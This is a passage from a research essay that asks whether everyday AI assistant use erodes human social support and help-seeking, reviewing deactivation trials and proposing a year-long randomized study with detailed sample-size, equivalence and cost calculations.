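The score is 1 for someone who never logged in and 0 for someone who used the platform as often as the comparison group. Being assigned to leave Facebook raised this score by 0.87 on average. The reported effect of 0.060 SD is adjusted for people who returned early, so the effect of being asked to leave was closer to 0.052 SD. The 0.052 figure is the one to compare with the −0.099 from the AI trial, although the trials measured different outcomes.

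### Is stopping the reverse of starting?

Giving up AI for two weeks could make people less lonely even if taking it up had not made them lonelier, because a break can have effects of its own. Participants knew which group they were in, and some may have treated the two weeks as a retreat and arranged to see friends. Colleagues may also be happy to answer questions for two weeks that they would resent after a year.

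People can also put off tasks they would use AI for until a short break ends. One of the Korean participants did this during the four-day break, and another said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment due. A long break would force such people to find help elsewhere or learn to do without it. The US trial also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out many of the people who depend on it most.

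A participant who gives up AI is still surrounded by people who use it, and may work in an office where everyone expects her to have asked ChatGPT first. Allcott and colleagues make a similar point about social media, noting that the effect of quitting might be different if many people stopped at once.

For Facebook, at least, researchers have studied the effects of both gaining and losing access. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared US colleges that got access to Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. Allcott and colleagues found that taking it away from adults in 2020 improved their emotional state by 0.060 SD. The effects are similar in size and opposite in direction, as they would be if stopping reversed the effects of starting. But early Facebook had no news feed and far fewer users, so the similarity could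 be a coincidence.

Zhao and colleagues present deactivation experiments as a complement to trials of new users, which will become harder to run as more people use AI. They don't recommend giving up AI and would rather see assistants that encourage people to talk to each other.

Their trial has several strengths. Everyone agreed to the same terms before random assignment, so a general willingness to give up AI can't explain the difference between the groups. Software blocked AI services in the browser and checked for new ChatGPT messages, so the researchers didn't have to rely only on participants' own reports. OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but had no role in the study, and the result was unfavorable to its product.

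For these reasons, the trial is good evidence that everyday AI use can reduce contact with other people in the short term, although the uneven dropout leaves some doubt. It is much weaker evidence about erosion over years. If long-term use had already led many participants to lose a friend, random assignment would spread those losses evenly between the groups, and the comparison would miss them unless the friendships revived within the two weeks.

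## Designing a study that could detect erosion

To detect slow erosion, researchers need to assign AI use at random, as the deactivation trial did, but for much longer than two weeks. A workable study would enrol about 3,000 adults, assign their AI use for 12 months, and survey them a final time six months later.

### Three groups of users

Participants would be adults who already use an AI assistant on most days, so the study would not depend on the shrinking pool of non-users. One group would keep using it as before. A second would use the same assistant, instructed to point users towards people they know. A third could still use AI for paid work, but could use it for anything else on only one day a week. Software would enforce this limit.

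Without the third group, the study couldn't show whether ordinary AI use erodes protective factors. It also needs the second group, because otherwise it might show that an assistant does harm but not what its developer should change. Exempting paid work means the study could miss losses like Marta's, whose questions about work used to prompt lunches with a colleague. But few people could agree to work without AI for a year.

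Kirk and colleagues have shown that researchers can randomise an assistant's manner for a month. The redesigned assistant could adopt a suggestion from *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and occasionally prompt users to share a concern with a friend, relative or professional. The paper also reports that only about 3% of conversations on general-purpose assistants involve emotional support, so the prompts should cover practical questions too. If Marta asks how to dispute a bill, the assistant could answer and then ask whether her sister has ever had to do the same.

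Everyone would have to accept all three possible assignments in advance, which would put many people off. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* screened 7,900 people, of whom 1,250 met its criteria and 625 took part. At that rate, researchers would need to screen about 38,000 people to enrol 3,000.

The study also needs to limit dropout. In the month before assignment, everyone would install the software and answer two surveys, so that people who find this too much leave before their departure could bias the comparison between groups. All three groups would get the same weekly payment, because unequal pay probably contributed to the uneven dropout in the deactivation trial. Researchers should collect phone numbers and postal addresses so that they can still reach people who leave the recruitment website.

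### What to measure and when

Each protective factor needs one main outcome, chosen in advance, and a check on behaviour.

| Factor | Main outcome | Behavioural check |
|---|---|---|
| Social support | Perceived support, with every item naming a person | How often a nominated friend says they are in touch |
| Help-seeking | Average likelihood of turning to each human source | Share of serious problems taken to a person within a month |
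| Accountability | Share of important decisions explained to a person before acting | Whether the friend heard about the decision beforehand |

Participants would complete a full survey every three months and answer a few questions each month about their most serious problem and most important decision. A random subset would skip the monthly questions, to show whether being asked them changes how people answer the full surveys.

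Help-seeking may change first. Shi and colleagues report a further result from the four-week ChatGPT trial, in which participants said before and after whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal conversations, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among those assigned to non-personal topics. This is a worrying sign after about five minutes of use a day, but the paper gives the change within each group, not a test of the difference between groups, and people may not act on their stated preferences.

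The software would stop blocking AI at month 12, and the last survey would follow at month 18. If the reduced-use group gained support and then lost it, AI use probably lowers support only while it continues. If the gain lasted, a year of reduced use was long enough for people to rebuild support. To learn whether heavy users can recover, researchers could move a random half of the usual-use group to reduced use at month 12 and see whether their support catches up with that of the original reduced-use group.

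### How many people the study needs

Suppose the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.10 SD. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 1,570

Adjusting for each person's starting score removes much of the variation between people. If scores at the start and end correlate at 0.7, the study needs only 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the people it would need without the adjustment, which is about 800 per group. If 20% will drop out, it has to enrol 800 ÷ 0.8, or about 1,000 per group.

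That figure is optimistic. Scores a year apart may correlate at only 0.5, which would raise the requirement to about 1,470 people per group, although averaging two surveys at the start and two at the end would offset some of the increase. Separately, testing three factors raises the risk of a false alarm, and holding the overall risk at 5% for each pair of groups takes about 1,330 people per group.

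The groups' chatbot use may also become more similar over time. In *Living with AI Companions*, 108 of the 439 people who returned after a year had stopped using chatbots of their own accord. If such changes shrank the difference in outcomes between groups from 0.10 SD to 0.075 SD, the study would need about 1,780 people per group.

The behavioural checks are even less sensitive. Suppose 800 people per group finish, 40% of them have a serious problem during the year, and 70% of those in one group take it to another person. The study could reliably detect a difference only if the share in the other group were about 60% or lower. The main outcome for help-seeking is therefore a score that every participant can give.

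### Showing that nothing important changed

If the study finds no significant difference, equivalence testing can show whether it ruled out an effect that matters or was too small to tell. Before collecting data, researchers choose the smallest change that would matter, here 0.10 SD in either direction. They then test separately whether the results rule out a loss that large and a gain that large. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between −0.10 and 0.10 SD, researchers can conclude that any average effect is too small to matter.

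With 800 people finishing in each group, the 90% interval would extend about 0.06 SD on either side of the estimate. An estimate of −0.01 would have an interval from −0.07 to 0.05, which is good evidence against erosion of the chosen size. An estimate of −0.06 would have an interval from −0.12 to 0.00, which would establish neither erosion nor its absence. If the true effect were exactly zero, the study would have about a 75% chance of demonstrating equivalence. Raising that chance to 80% would require enrolling about 1,090 people per group.

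The conclusion depends on the chosen margin, so researchers need a reason for it. The deactivation trial found effects of about 0.10 SD, but that doesn't show whether a change of that size matters to anyone. A better method is to survey a pilot group twice, six months apart, and ask in the second survey whether they have fewer people to rely on than before. Suppose those who answer "somewhat fewer" have lost an average of three points on a scale with an SD of 6. An average loss of 0.10 SD across all users could then mean that one in five had lost a noticeable amount of support. Researchers who think one in ten is too many would need a margin of 0.05 SD and four times as many participants.

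### Why buffering is so much harder

Researchers may also want to know whether usual AI use does more damage to people under heavy strain than to everyone else. The statistician Andrew Gelman works through this kind of problem in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If half the sample is under strain, each of the four averages being compared comes from only a quarter of the participants, so the difference between the two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. If that difference is also half the size of the overall effect, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the study needs 4², or 16, times as many people to detect the difference as reliably as the overall effect.

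The factor of 16 assumes the effect is fairly similar in both halves of the sample. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* bases its recommended sample sizes on whether an effect weakens, vanishes or reverses in the second group. The table applies this approach to two groups from the proposed study, with the same correlation and dropout as before.

| Effect under strain (SD) | Effect on others (SD) | Average effect | Difference | People needed in total |
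|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.125 | −0.075 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 32,000 |
| −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 8,000 |
| −0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 2,000 |

A study of 2,000 people could therefore detect damage confined to people under strain, but it would probably miss damage that was only somewhat worse for them. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half its size. If the estimated interaction is statistically significant, it will on average be more than three times too large.

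Testing whether AI weakens buffering requires a further analysis, with distress as the outcome, that compares how much support softens the effect of a stressor in the usual-use and reduced-use groups. This is a difference between two interactions, so the standard error doubles again. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take about 128,000 people, even if half of them had a major stressor during the year.

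No trial of paid volunteers will be that large. Researchers could instead recruit people who will all face the same trouble on a known date, such as workers at a factory that is about to close. They could also send participants daily prompts, since an ordinary month contains many small stressors, and compare each person's reactions on bad days with their reactions on good ones. But support may help differently after a rude email than after a redundancy.

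### Could companions widen the gap between users?

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, *Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) argues that people with strong relationships use companions to supplement them, for example by rehearsing a difficult conversation. It also argues that isolated people are more likely to use a companion in place of human contact, and may gradually lose social skills through lack of practice. The paper is a framework built on existing studies and doesn't claim to settle cause and effect, as the blog SmarterArticles points out in *The Loneliness Divide* (2026).

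According to SmarterArticles, Robert Kraut's team found in 2002 that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. The difference could plausibly be larger with AI companions, because a lonely person in a 1990s chat room was at least talking to other people.

The compensation view predicts the opposite, that isolated people gain most. Survey results are mixed. Hu's fit the inequality argument better, while those in *The Rise of AI Companions* fit the compensation view. The proposed study could better distinguish the two views by testing what happens when people cut back. Reduced use should help isolated people most if the inequality argument is right, and help them least or even hurt them if the compensation view is right.

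The last row of the table describes the strongest version of the inequality argument, with isolated users in place of people under strain. Isolated people lose, well-connected people gain, and the average effect is zero. About 2,000 people would be enough to detect this if half are isolated. If only a fifth are, the study needs about 56% more. Researchers should therefore recruit a higher proportion of isolated people than exists in the population, then weight the results to estimate the average effect on all users.

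They should also preregister the comparison by publishing the plan before they see any results. The plan would name one characteristic, such as the number of people a participant could confide in before assignment, along with the cut-off and the predicted direction. It would also commit them to testing the difference between the groups directly. *Living with AI Companions* lists five characteristics that might matter: loneliness, support from people, attachment style, earlier mental health and reasons for using a companion. Testing all five on three outcomes would give a 54% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests were independent. Analyses outside the plan are still worth doing, but only as a source of ideas for the next study.

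### When the assistant changes during the study

Developers replace their models far more often than once a year. Researchers could pay for access to a frozen version, but participants might abandon it for something better, and the results would describe a product no longer in use. It is better to let the model change and to update the usual and redesigned assistants on the same day.

An update could still erase the difference between the two versions, for example if the new standard model also starts suggesting that users call a friend. Researchers could detect this by running the same few hundred test conversations through both versions every week. They could also enroll people in four waves, three months apart, so that an update would reach some participants in their second month and others in their eleventh. This would let them distinguish the update's effect from the effect of time spent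 in the study.

### When participants know each other

Suppose Marta is in the reduced-use group and her sister is in the usual-use group. Marta starts calling twice a week, and both sisters feel better supported. Because the sister's gain improves the usual-use group's results, the study would underestimate the benefit of cutting back. If the sister isn't in the study, her gain goes unrecorded. *Living with AI Companions* suggests that many small losses of such support could weaken networks and trust across a whole community, which a trial of unconnected individuals can't detect.

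Assigning whole households or friendship groups to the same condition prevents the first problem, but it reduces precision because people who know each other tend to have similar scores. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between members' scores, the study would need 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, times as many people. To measure the benefit to others, researchers could ask most members of some groups, but only a few members of other groups, to reduce their AI use, then compare the people whose own use stayed the same across the two kinds of group.

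### Is a year long enough?

In the deactivation trial, the two-week group's lead in daily social interactions grew by 0.014 SD a day, so the effect may not have reached its full size when the trial ended. That rate can't continue, because it would add up to more than 5 SD in a year. Surveys every three months would show where the effect levels off.

Some effects may also fade. According to SmarterArticles, Kraut's team reported in 1998 that new internet users became slightly lonelier, but later found that the harm had largely disappeared in the same households. Other effects may take a year to appear. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Friendships may lapse even more slowly, so researchers should ask participants for permission to contact them again after three and five years.

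### Protecting participants in distress

Excluding everyone with severe problems would remove the people for whom protective factors matter most, although it would be the simplest precaution. Cathy Fang, who led the four-week ChatGPT trial, said in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* that a follow-up could screen for people who are already severely lonely. Her trial also left out under-18s, who are still learning social skills and need a separate study with parental consent.

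The monthly questions could include a short distress scale, and a clinician would phone anyone who scores above a set level. Because these calls are help from a person, researchers would have to leave them out of the help-seeking results. Participants in the reduced-use group should be able to unblock AI at any time without losing money, and uses such as translation or reading aloud for a blind person should never count towards the limit. The redesigned assistant should ask users who they feel safe talking to, because the nearest relative may be the cause of the trouble. An independent board would compare crises across the groups every few months and could stop the study.

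### The cost, and a cheaper first step

Paying 3,000 people $20 a week for a year would cost about $3.1 million before any salaries. The $20 is half what the deactivation trial paid per week, on the guess that people will accept less for cutting back than for stopping. The results would arrive more than two years after recruitment began. Denton and colleagues similarly complain that long studies are hard to run at scale and usually produce evidence only after developers have built the model.

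A panel with short experiments inside it would cost much less. *Living with AI Companions* paid $10 per survey for its follow-up. At that rate, surveying 3,000 people four times a year would cost $120,000. Every three months, researchers could ask a random 600 of them to give up AI for four weeks, which would add $96,000 each time at $40 per person per week. The panel would show whether people's support was falling, and the breaks would show whether AI caused any part of the decline that reverses quickly. Only the year-long trial could reveal the cause of a slow loss that a month without AI can't reverse.

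The cheaper combination is still the better place to start, because it would produce its first results within months and show whether people can tolerate longer restrictions. The comparison of two assistants needn't wait for those results. A company could run it for a year at little extra cost, since its users would be using an assistant anyway, and independent researchers could survey those who agreed. Companies and researchers already have the necessary contacts. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) reports on a November 2025 workshop, organised by Stanford researchers with Anthropic, where academics met staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI.
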